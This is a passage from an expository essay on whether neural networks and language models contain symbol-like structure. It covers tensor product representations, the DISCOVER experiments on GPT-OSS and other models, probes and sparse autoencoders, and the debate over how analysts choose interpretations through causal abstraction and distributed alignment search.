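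Smolensky replies that this argument works only against networks with one unit per concept or per thought, a design he also rejects. In a distributed network, the vector for a whole can contain patterns for its parts, as in his coffee example. But that example only concerns which parts are present. A similar subtraction could find John, the girl and loving in the vectors for both sentences. An answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn also has to explain how the vectors represent who loves whom.

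### How a vector can record who chases whom

If the vector for cats is (1, 0), the vector for dogs is (0, 1), and a network encodes a sentence by adding the vectors for its words, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same encoding, which is (1, 1) plus the vector for the verb. Adding vectors for the grammatical positions doesn't help. If subject is (1, 0) and object is (1, 1), the two nouns and two positions add up to (3, 2) in either order. Cognitive scientists call the problem of tying each element to its position the binding problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem also arises in arithmetic and logic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P".

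A network could give the two sentences different sums by using a separate direction for every combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. But a language model would then need an independent direction for every word in every position, and having the one for cats-as-subject would not help it represent cats-as-object.

Smolensky's solution, which he published in full in 1990, is to multiply the vector for each element of a structure by the vector for its position. He calls the elements fillers and the positions roles. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written with ⊗, is a table of all the products of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. Here the rows correspond to entries of the filler and the columns to entries of the role. In the table below, a semicolon separates the two rows of a matrix.

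| Sentence | Subject ⊗ | Object ⊗ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | cats: [1 0; 0 0] | dogs: [0 0; 1 1] | [1 0; 1 1] |
| Dogs chase cats | dogs: [0 0; 1 0] | cats: [1 1; 0 0] | [1 1; 1 0] |

The sums now differ, although both sentences use the same four vectors. Such a sum is a tensor product representation (TPR). The example leaves out the verb, which would have its own role and add the same term to both sums.

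We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying its matrix by (1, −1). The first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. Doing the same with the second sentence gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs. This step, called unbinding, works because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector, so it keeps whatever fills the subject role and cancels whatever fills the object role. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead gives the object. Multiplying by the subject vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs, because the two role vectors overlap. Unbinding is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and can still be quite accurate if that condition fails.

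TPRs give Smolensky a better answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn than the coffee example does. Like the coffee pattern, the pattern for cats changes with context. It is [1 0; 0 0] when cats are the subject and [1 1; 0 0] when they are the object. But in a TPR a rule determines the change, and any system that can encode one of the sentences with these vectors can encode the other.

Smolensky proposed tensor product representations (TPRs) as a way for a designer to put symbol structures into a network. In 1990 he thought that the learning methods of the time were probably too weak for networks to develop representations of language by themselves. Later research therefore had to examine whether trained networks have anything like TPRs.

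### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy, Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky himself test this with a method called DISCOVER. They start with a trained network, the target, whose activation vectors they want to understand. For each input, they specify by hand which fillers and roles they think it contains. They then train a second model to reproduce the target's vector E with the formula

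E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Training adjusts only the filler vectors f, the role vectors r, the matrix W and the constant vector b. W turns the summed products into a vector of the right length, and can also stretch or rotate them in case the target holds the same structure in a stretched or rotated form. The researchers then replace E with the formula's result, run the rest of the target network, and count how often its output is still correct.

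McCoy and colleagues' running example is a recurrent network that reads a list of letters one by one, compresses it into a single vector of 64 numbers, and then produces the list in reverse from that vector. They trained ten copies on lists of up to six letters. All ten reversed every test list correctly, so the vector must record both the letters and their order. The letters are the obvious fillers, but several schemes for the roles are plausible. The table shows the roles each scheme assigns to the list Q M Z C, and how many roles it needs for all the lists.

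| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| Right to left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last | 6 |
| Both directions | 1st and 4th from end | 2nd and 3rd from end | 3rd and 2nd from end | 4th and last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end | 729 |
| No positions | present | present | present | present | 1 |

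With roles for both directions, the formula was at least 99.98 per cent accurate on all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did almost as well, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. Left-to-right roles and the scheme without positions did poorly.

The formula's success is informative because it could easily have failed. A TPR with left-to-right roles, for example, has to satisfy the equation

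TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = TPR(VMZ)

and nothing in the design of a recurrent network requires its vectors to obey such equations. Nor is it enough to have many adjustable numbers. The neighbour scheme, which Rumelhart and McClelland used in their model of the English past tense, has far more roles than the scheme with both directions but did worse in every comparison.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs, including the transformer, and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. With roles for both directions, average accuracy was 97.3 per cent for one of the twelve combinations and above 99 per cent for the others. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. For these networks, even the scheme without positions gave a reasonably good approximation. This suggests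 that networks develop positional structure mainly when a task requires it.

### Whole sentences in a full stop

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so no single vector obviously encodes a sentence. The researchers chose the vector for the full stop, the first token at which the model has processed the whole sentence.

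They first checked that the full stop's vector contains the sentence. For each model, they trained a separate decoder at each of five layers to reconstruct the preceding text word for word from that vector alone. The decoders were always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They were typically right more than 85 per cent of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than half the time for complex sentences with subordinate clauses or passives.

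The researchers then gave the same decoders vectors from the DISCOVER formula. For simple sentences, with roles for subject, verb and object, accuracy stayed perfect. For lists, the formula's vectors did about as well as the models' own when it used roles for both directions. For complex sentences, the formula's vectors did better than the ones they approximated. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96 per cent from the formula's.

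McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have a filler-role structure blurred by noise, and that the formula supplies the same structure without the noise. This is plausible, because the decoder learned only from the model's vectors and is unlikely to have learned to rely on a structure they lack. But accuracy is a limited measure of how closely the formula matches those vectors, because it measures only how often the output is right. The formula receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore information the model has lost, and a formula that does this scores higher than one that reproduces the vectors faithfully.

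In complex sentences, roles based on grammar did clearly worse than roles based on counting words from both ends. The researchers suspected that the decoders' task, repeating words in order, might favour the counting roles, so they trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead. The counting roles still did better. At the full stop, these models seem to keep word order more than syntax.

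### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar in GPT-OSS

These experiments cannot show that the language models use the structure, because a separately trained decoder extracted it. McCoy and colleagues therefore studied one of the models, GPT-OSS, more closely. They gave it six tasks in four domains long associated with symbolic theories. In arithmetic, it evaluated expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3. In logic, it was given two premises and four possible conclusions, and had to choose the first conclusion that followed. In computing, it predicted what a short Python program would return. In language, it turned active sentences into passive ones, past-tense sentences into the present, and statements into questions. GPT-OSS got 76 per cent of the logic problems right, 94 per cent of the passives, and more than 96 per cent in each of the other tasks.

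This time the researchers replaced the vectors for all the tokens that varied from one problem to the next, at all 25 layers, and let GPT-OSS produce its answer from the replacements. The most successful scheme assumed that each token's vector encodes that token and all the tokens before it, with roles specific to the task. Under this scheme, the vector for "helped" in "The spy helped the poet" encodes "The", "spy" and "helped". The role of "spy" in that vector combines the position of "spy" as the subject noun with the position of "helped" as the verb. With these roles, accuracy was within 2.36 per cent of the unaltered model's in every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

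Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse, which suggests that GPT-OSS combines several filler-role pairs in one vector. Roles based on counting positions did only slightly worse than grammatical roles in the three language tasks. As with the full stops, the researchers measured how often the answers were correct. The evidence that the formula captures GPT-OSS's states would be stronger if the fit also led the model to the same wrong conclusions in logic that it normally reaches.

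### Moving a word into another role

A TPR is a sum, so one can remove a constituent by subtracting its product and insert another by adding its product. In the worked example, subtracting cats ⊗ subject from [1 0; 1 1] and adding dogs ⊗ subject gives [0 0; 2 1], the matrix for "dogs chase dogs". If a network's vectors are approximately TPRs, the same edits should work on them. These edits alter almost every number in the vector, so they do not depend on a unit that stands for the subject.

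McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of edit to GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and found that the model responded as intended 90.3 per cent of the time on average. The table shows some of their results, most of which are above that average.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
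| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

In one arithmetic example, GPT-OSS is given −2 + 3 × −4, and the edit replaces the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. To move an adjective, the researchers keep the filler and change its role. When GPT-OSS is given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtract "polite" as a modifier of the object and add it as a modifier of the subject. The model then behaves as if the economists were polite. When they edit only the word's own vector and leave its traces in the vectors of later words, changes of filler still work almost as well, but changes of role work much less often. GPT-OSS appears to store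 a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread its structural relations over many tokens.

Moving an adjective from the object to the subject also changes its position in the sentence, so the edits might only affect word order. To test this, the researchers used pairs of sentences in which the adjective's position changes in the same way but its grammatical role changes differently. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth. If only word order mattered, an edit computed for one sentence should work equally well on the other. Edits succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on the kind of sentence they were computed for. When swapped, they almost never worked in most cases, but with some relative clauses they worked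 up to 61 per cent of the time, so word order seems to account for part of the effect.

### Fillers in roles that the formula has not seen

A close fit does not show that a network combines fillers and roles systematically, because with enough dimensions the formula can use an unrelated vector for each filler-role pair. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this by building a network without systematic binding, in which each pair had its own random vector, and showing that DISCOVER still fitted it well.

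To separate the two possibilities, they hid certain pairs from the formula during its training. For letter lists, the training examples never had A in first place or C in third. If a network derives its vectors from separate fillers and roles, the formula can work out the vector for A in first place from examples of A elsewhere and other letters in first place. If every pair has an unrelated vector, those examples don't help. The formula can at best place the letters from familiar pairs correctly and assign the others to the remaining slots at random. Three letters fit into three slots in six ways, so the chance of getting them all right is one in six. For n unseen pairs, it is 1/n!.

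The formula failed completely with unseen pairs on the network with unrelated vectors, as it should. It did well on a network whose vectors were designed to be TPRs. Results were well above chance for all but one type of the trained networks that worked with letters when there were several unseen pairs. They were also well above chance for the seven language models, except at the earliest layer of some, and for GPT-OSS on every task but arithmetic.

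Some of these results depend on an extra term in training that penalises the formula for using many dimensions, which discourages it from learning a separate vector for every pair. The formula didn't need this penalty for two of GPT-OSS's language tasks, but it did for the full stops. In a trial with three of the language models and five unseen pairs per example, accuracy was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. In arithmetic with two unseen pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 8 to only 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The formula fits GPT-OSS's arithmetic well for familiar pairs, so it may be using separate vectors for numbers in particular places. McCoy and colleagues don't explain this exception.

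A network with systematic vectors may still behave unsystematically. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Linzen of networks that translated sentences into representations of their meaning. When a network had met "hedgehog" only as a subject, it often made mistakes when "hedgehog" was the object. Fodor and Pylyshyn say people don't have this kind of gap. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for the combinations they have encountered. DISCOVER cannot rule this out, because the researchers hid pairs only from the formula, not from the network.

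Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that nothing about networks in general makes them systematic, though they did not deny that some might be. TPRs show how a network can be systematic, and DISCOVER suggests that many trained networks partly are. But the hedgehog errors show that training doesn't guarantee systematicity.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders as forms of unbinding

If language models contain filler-role structure, that structure should also explain why other interpretability methods work. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) derives four of these methods from TPRs and tests the derivations.

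One is the linear probe. In the worked case, a linear probe for the subject multiplies the matrix by (1, −1) and takes dot products of the result with the vectors for cats and dogs. Using (0, 1) instead, with the same noun vectors, gives a probe for the object. Researchers normally train two such probes separately. Zhang and McCoy built them from a single fitted formula, and these were largely as accurate as trained probes.

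They treat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) similarly, with one learned feature for each filler-role pair, such as "actor as subject". On average, the SAEs they built from the formula accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the activation vectors, slightly less than trained ones. An ordinary SAE lists "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate dictionary entries, so its dictionary can be correct without showing how the directions are related. A TPR derives both from one vector for "actor".

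The other two methods are analogies and patching. If the vectors are TPRs, changing the second digit of a list from 1 to 5 should change its vector by the same amount whatever the other digits are. In small recurrent networks, analogies based on such differences picked out the right list 99.2 per cent of the time. For patching, Zhang and McCoy used the formula to calculate how a model's vectors would differ between two sentences with different subjects. In three language models, patching with these calculated differences had almost exactly the same effects as patching with real activations from a second run.

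The fit is not always this close. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the formula accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in models designed to produce sentence vectors, but Zhang and McCoy report only that it accounted for more than 60 per cent in ordinary language models. Unbinding is much harder in practice than in the worked example. Some of their formulas compressed 4,096 products into 256 numbers, and recovering the products required a carefully tuned approximation. In one test, an exact inverse recovered the products from the formula's own vectors but not from the network's, although the two sets were closely correlated. Zhang and McCoy say they have no principled explanation for when recovery works.

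### Grammar in single units and attention heads

Parts of networks that deal with one grammatical property at a time are a different kind of evidence for symbols. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) collects many examples. Durrani and colleagues found a unit in the language model RoBERTa that responds to verbs in the simple past. Bau and colleagues changed the activation of one unit in a translation model, and the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" switched from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados". Both are correct, but the second refers to political parties. Clark and colleagues found an attention head, a component that passes information from one token to another, that links possessives such as "its" to the nouns they belong to, even across five intervening tokens.

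Boleda explains how continuous networks can behave in this way. A nonlinear function such as the sigmoid changes gradually when its input is near zero, but is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs, where it acts like a switch. Networks can therefore learn to be gradual in some respects and nearly discrete in others. She argues that both are useful for processing language. In English, "a student are crossing the street" is wrong, but "a group of students are crossing the street" is acceptable, because the meaning of "group" affects the grammar. No fixed rule determines the choice between "fast" and "swift". On her view, language models are a synthesis of the symbolic and distributed approaches, and we should not expect to reduce them to symbol systems.

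Some of her evidence counts against one of Smolensky's claims. A unit for the simple past has a meaning that grammarians have a name for, so it is more than a tiny part of a pattern. But speakers don't usually think about past tense when they talk, so such a unit also fits his category of symbols with meanings below the level of conscious concepts. He says much of linguistics uses symbols of this kind.

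Boleda calls a part of a network "near-symbolic" if it is small and causally involved in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. This requirement is weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, because a unit for masculine gender, or for a whole thought, could meet it without entering into any symbol structure. Many of the parts she describes are also less specialised than the examples suggest. One study found that about 90 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated properties. Boleda replies that the other 10 per cent are striking, since networks benefit from reusing their parts and did not need to develop specialised ones. She admits that her definition is fuzzy and agrees with a reviewer that no one has yet shown that these mechanisms function as symbolic components in a larger sense.

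### Whether a good approximation refutes the subsymbolic view

The DISCOVER formula is formal and tractable, and its fillers are ordinary words and numbers. If it were also complete and precise, it would be a counterexample, at least for these networks, to Smolensky's hypothesis 8c on the limits of descriptions in terms of concepts.

The symbolic account isn't complete. The formula describes the vectors that a network produces, but McCoy and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the network calculates tensor products to produce them. They compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow. They also chose tasks that a short symbolic program could solve perfectly, and note that this isn't true of much of natural language. Arithmetic and Python are not the hardest tests of Hypothesis 8c, because it is about intuition, where Smolensky expected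 descriptions in terms of concepts to do worst.

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions. Eliminativists think that theories of the mind can do without symbols. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think that a successful network must contain a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues favour a view between these two, which they call limitivism and trace to Smolensky's 1988 article. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. They cite the edits to GPT-OSS, which usually but not always succeeded, and the full stops, where a cleaned-up structure worked better than the real one.

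Smolensky predicted something like this in 1988, when he compared symbolic theories to Newtonian mechanics. The new results also strengthen his position against Antony and Levine, who wanted more than correct inputs and outputs. The DISCOVER formula describes the states between input and output, and changing those states according to the formula usually has the predicted effect.

But an imperfect fit is weak evidence for limitivism over implementation. The voltages in a digital chip only approximate the values that engineers call 0 and 1, but nobody concludes that the chip only approximately runs its program. If the deviations are noise, implementationalists can accept every result and say that GPT-OSS is a noisy symbol system. If they help the model handle meanings that no rule captures, Smolensky is right that the symbolic description leaves out something essential. McCoy and colleagues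 lean towards the second possibility but regard the matter as open. They also don't say which limit they have in mind, though they list unlimited training, network size and numerical precision among the candidates. Some of the edits may have failed because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, rather than because of anything in GPT-OSS.

The results are harder to reconcile with Stich's view that science would discard symbols as it discarded caloric. DISCOVER did not test his prediction about what happens when a network changes its beliefs. But it found filler vectors that work in many roles, including some they never filled in the data used to fit the formula, and that change what the model does. Stich could still say that these vectors are too unlike traditional symbols to count, since an analyst has to extract them from a sum.

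### Whether the network itself uses the structure

A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could also object that the products in a TPR exist only as terms in a sum, like the 3 and the 4 in a total of 7. In the written sentence "cats chase dogs", by contrast, the word "cats" is on the page, and a rule can act on it. An analyst who knows the role vectors can recover the fillers from the sum by unbinding, but the fillers explain what the network does only if the network's own operations respond to them.

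The edits suggest that they do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the formula correctly predicts how GPT-OSS's vectors change when "polite" moves from the tourists to the economists, the edited vectors will be close to those the model would have had for the other sentence. The model will then respond as it would to that sentence, whatever its later operations are. Any accurate formula would allow such edits. Their success shows that the formula captures the differences that matter for behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model processes them.

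Replacing all the vectors provides somewhat better evidence. The formula only adds up contributions from the individual tokens of the problem, and GPT-OSS still has to work out the answer from the result. Since it nearly always does so about as well as before, its remaining operations must be able to extract who did what, or which number comes first, from filler-role sums alone. They are therefore sensitive to structure, but they may not extract it by unbinding, or by any step that treats all fillers alike, as a symbolic rule would. McCoy and colleagues leave how later parts of a network process the structure to future research.

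One of Boleda's examples comes closest to such a step. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a group of attention heads that together find the names in the text, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. These steps depend on where names occur and whether they are repeated, not on who Mary and John are, much as the rule for PARENT(x, y) applies to any two people. When the researchers disabled some of the heads, others partly compensated. Merullo and colleagues found the same mechanism in a larger GPT-2 model, which also used parts of the mechanism to name the colour of an object. This is evidence of a form-sensitive operation, but only for a narrow type of sentence, and the researchers did not test whether the vectors it works on are TPRs.

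## The view that the analyst chooses the interpretation

Smolensky and the defenders of symbols disagree about what network variables mean, but both sides assume that some interpretations are right and others wrong. Dietrich and Fields reject this assumption in their 1988 commentary. On their view, an analyst may interpret a system at any level, in whatever way helps to explain what the analyst wants to explain.

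### Two charges against Smolensky

Dietrich and Fields first argue that networks and ordinary computers do not differ in any way that matters to the debate. A network's state is a vector of activations, which a finite grid of states can approximate as closely as one likes. Running the network traces a path through the grid, just as running a program traces a path through the states of a computer, and one can view either path as a search for a solution. A deterministic network is also as rigid as a deterministic program. They conclude that the philosophical dispute over connectionism is about semantics (how to interpret a machine's behaviour), not architecture.

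They then argue that Smolensky makes two hidden assumptions. One is that psychology has a lowest level. He holds that descriptions in terms of concepts only approximate what the units do (hypothesis 8c). By the same reasoning, descriptions of units might only approximate descriptions of neurons, and descriptions of neurons might only approximate biochemistry. They say Smolensky can treat descriptions of units as exact only if he assumes that units are the lowest level with a psychological interpretation.

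The other assumption is that each level has its own proper meanings, with concepts belonging to patterns and finer-grained meanings to single units. Dietrich and Fields ask what prevents a theorist from stipulating that certain patterns mean certain concepts. People interpret one another in terms of concepts all the time, without calculating anything from the underlying dynamics. Dietrich and Fields add that Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same two assumptions but prefer the level of concepts. In Dietrich and Fields's own account, which they credit to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, an interpretation only has to be coherent within its level and serve the analyst's explanatory goals. An analyst may therefore interpret a neuron as representing grandmothers, and revise the interpretation if it proves useless.

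In his reply, Smolensky says that they use "level" in a different sense from his. His levels differ in how much of the network one interprets at once. Mapping the state of a single unit onto a grandmother is an interpretation at the subconceptual level, while mapping the joint state of many units onto her is one at the conceptual level. He does not directly answer the charge about a lowest level, but elsewhere in the reply he accepts that neural, subconceptual and conceptual accounts can all be scientific explanations, and that there may be many levels between neurons and concepts.

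This clears up the terminology but not the question about stipulation. An analyst needs some reason to prefer one assignment of meanings to another, whether interpreting one unit or a thousand.

### One device, two functions

For example, suppose a device has four internal states, A, B, C and D. It moves to the next state at each clock tick and returns to A after D. The table shows two ways to read the states as numbers.

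| Change of state | Reading A, B, C, D as 0, 1, 2, 3 | Reading A, B, C, D as 0, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| B to C | 1 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| C to D | 2 to 3 | 2 to 1 |
| D to A | 3 to 0 | 1 to 0 |

In the middle column the device adds 1 at each tick, and in the right-hand column it subtracts 1, starting again when it runs out of numbers. Both readings give each state a fixed number and predict every tick correctly, even after someone tampers with the device. If someone pushes it from A into C, for example, it will go to D next. One reading predicts a 3 and the other a 1, and in each case that is the number the reading assigns to D.

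Dietrich and Fields could accept this. If the device sits at the entrance to a car park, one reading suits an engineer who wants to count the cars and the other suits one who wants to count the free spaces. But an analyst could also let the labels change over time, so that A means 2 on its first appearance, B means 3, C means 5, D means 7, and A means 11 when it appears again. The device would then "compute" the prime numbers, although the analyst supplied all of them. Dietrich and Fields may intend their demand for coherence to exclude such readings, but they don't say exactly what it requires.

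Stricter requirements would exclude labels that an analyst assigns after the fact. If the mapping from states to meanings has to stay fixed, A cannot mean both 2 and 11. The mapping should also be simple, because a complicated one can contain the answers itself. It should work on new cases, which such labels cannot guarantee. And interventions should have the effects we would expect if the interpretation were correct. Suppose the device has a lamp that glows in states A and B. On the counting-up interpretation, the lamp reliably indicates a number below 2. But unscrewing it does not change the next state, so the device does not use the lamp to count.

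*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) justifies the requirement about interventions by treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. Such an explanation has to identify what makes a difference to the outcome, answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and allow some control, at least in principle. The prime-number reading does none of this. Fixed equations such as the DISCOVER formula can do better, but an analyst still has to propose the variables.

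### Swapping one variable between two runs

Causal abstraction makes the demand about interventions precise. The analyst treats the proposed algorithm and the network as two causal systems, and checks whether changes to corresponding parts have corresponding effects.

In one task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the input is four items, and the correct answer is "yes" if the left pair and the right pair both match or if neither does. With letters in place of the paper's vectors, the correct answer for K K M P is "no", because only the left pair matches. One possible algorithm first works out a truth value for each pair and then compares the two values.

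To test whether a network works like this, a researcher needs a second input, called the source, in which the left pair doesn't match, such as R T S S. The first input is called the base. If the algorithm runs on the base but takes its left truth value from the source, both truth values are "false", so the answer changes to "yes". The researcher then runs the network on both inputs and copies the part that supposedly holds the left truth value from the source run into the base run. If the interpretation is right, the network's answer should also change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

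The hard part is to find what to copy, because a variable may extend over many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns this from examples. It multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix Q that rotates the axes, and reserves some of the new axes for the variable. A swap then produces the vector

h′ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh_base + DQh_source]

where I is the identity matrix and D is a matrix that keeps the entries on the reserved axes and sets the others to zero. The formula takes the reserved entries from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back.

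For example, suppose a layer has two units and Q rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Apart from a constant factor, the new coordinates are the sum of the two units and the difference between them. The base (3, 1) has sum 4 and difference 2, and the source (4, 6) has sum 10. Copying only the sum from the source into the base gives a vector with sum 10 and difference 2, which is (6, 4). Copying single units could not have produced this vector, because the first unit was not at 6 in either run and the second was not at 4.

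Q is arbitrary at the start. The researcher continues running the network from h′, compares its output with the algorithm's, and adjusts Q to reduce the error, without changing the network's weights. After many adjustments, the researcher measures accuracy on pairs of inputs that were not used to adjust Q.

### Number variables in small networks

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used DAS to study how small networks keep track of quantity. They adapted a task that psychologists had given to people whose language has no number words. A network reads a series of demonstration tokens and then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. No token in the data names a number. The quantities ranged from 1 to 20, and training left out 4, 9, 14 and 17. The researchers analysed only networks that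 had reached more than 99 per cent accuracy.

Two simple programs could solve the task. The Up-Down program keeps one count, which rises with each demonstration token, falls with each response token and ends the sequence at zero. The Up-Up program keeps separate counts of demonstrations and responses and stops when they are equal. Both also record which phase of the task they are in. They give identical outputs but respond differently to interventions. Suppose a network that works like Up-Down has read six demonstration tokens and produced two responses. If a researcher replaces its count of 4 with a count of 1 from another run, it should produce one more response and stop. Grant and colleagues counted a swap as successful only if every later response token and the end of the sequence were correct.

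They first studied recurrent networks, which carry a single vector from one step to the next. When demonstrations and responses used different tokens, the networks matched Up-Down better than Up-Up, as if they had developed one variable for the count and another for the phase. Single units did not work as these variables. In one network with 20 units, two units closely followed the count, but swapping both had the intended effect only 39.9 per cent of the time, and the errors showed no consistent pattern.

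The count was also less discrete than a variable in a computer program. Swaps worked less well as the numbers got larger and as the old and new counts got farther apart, and the decline was fairly smooth in both cases. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables graded and "symbol-like". They compare these patterns to the size and distance effects in human number tasks, although people find two numbers harder to compare when they are close together, not far apart. Part of the decline may come from experience, because a network that counts to 20 passes through the small numbers every time.

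The results were less clear when the same token served for both demonstration and response. When Q was a rotation, neither program was a good fit for the GRU, a type of recurrent network. A third program, written to match what the researchers saw in the activations, reached only 58.1 per cent accuracy. They then allowed Q to be a more general linear map, whose new axes need not be at right angles. Accuracy rose above 95 per cent for the variables of Up-Down, but also for the two counts of Up-Up. This is possible because the single count of Up-Down equals the difference between the two counts of Up-Up, and a linear map can calculate differences.

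For these networks, the choice between the two programs depends partly on the analyst, as Dietrich and Fields would expect. Grant and colleagues conclude only that a researcher can recover a distinct count and phase and use them to control the output, not that the networks have these variables. But linear maps did not make every program fit. For another program, accuracy was 72.2 per cent in networks trained with different tokens and 89.4 per cent in those with the same token.

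Two-layer transformers solved the task differently. When the researchers replaced the whole vector at the latest step, after the first layer, with one from a different sequence, the original behaviour continued about 95 per cent of the time. A network that stored a running count in that vector would have lost the count. These transformers seem to recompute the total from the tokens at every step. A program that assigns 1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token, then sums these values, reached 80 per cent accuracy under DAS. It reached 93.5 per cent when the training sequences included blank tokens, which prevented the networks from relying on position.

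Recurrent networks and transformers both give the right answers, so someone who looked only at behaviour could say that each keeps a running count. Interventions support this interpretation for the recurrent networks with separate tokens but provide evidence against it for the transformers. The analyst proposes an interpretation but does not decide whether it passes this test.

### Maps that contain the answers

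This defence assumes that rotations are the right maps to use. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that, and there is evidence that networks encode some properties nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues therefore ask what happens if the map can be any function that has an inverse. They prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, if five assumptions hold:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as there are with strings of text.
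- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can identify the input from the vector, then send the altered vector to one that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. As in the trick with the prime numbers, the map itself contains the answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

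They also trained nonlinear maps to test whether such a map could be found, since the proof shows only that one exists. On the task with two pairs, the most complex map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy with networks whose weights were still random. They then tested language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm records whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B and picks the recipient accordingly. With nonlinear maps, it fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. It also fitted, though less well, trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

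A random network has not learned to find the recipient, so this success can't be evidence of how it does so. The usual check on held-out sentences did not expose the problem. Accuracy was low only when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the search. A reading's success on new inputs is therefore more informative the more those inputs differ from the ones used to find the reading.

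Researchers could allow only linear maps. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability, whereas a complex map was nearly perfect from the start. But the non-linear representation dilemma is that researchers who assume networks encode properties linearly cannot also use the results as evidence that they do, while researchers who drop the assumption have no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps where they have reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise to weigh accuracy against complexity case by case.

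Analysts still have a reason, independent of taste, to favour simple maps. A layer can read a direction with a single weighted sum. If the analyst needs a separate eight-layer network to recover a variable, the model itself may have no part that does the same computation. This argument is strongest for the layer directly after the vector, since several later layers together can also compute complicated functions.

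### A false reading that passes the test

Simple maps also have problems. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. An analyst proposes the false theory that the model writes "is" after "man" and "are" after "woman". Suppose that one of the model's layers contains a direction for grammatical number, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and that the model writes "are" when this value is positive. Now add a unit that has the value −3 for men and 3 for women but no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

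The map from the earlier example, which measures sums and differences, can make this idle unit look important. Suppose the base is "The man next to the counter", with values (−3, −1) for gender and number, and the source is "The woman next to the counter", with values (3, −1). The sums are −4 and 2. If the analyst copies the source's sum and keeps the base's difference of −2, the result is (0, 2). Number is now positive, so the model writes "are". In normal operation the model never uses gender to choose the verb, so the map has created the connection that the intervention appears to confirm.

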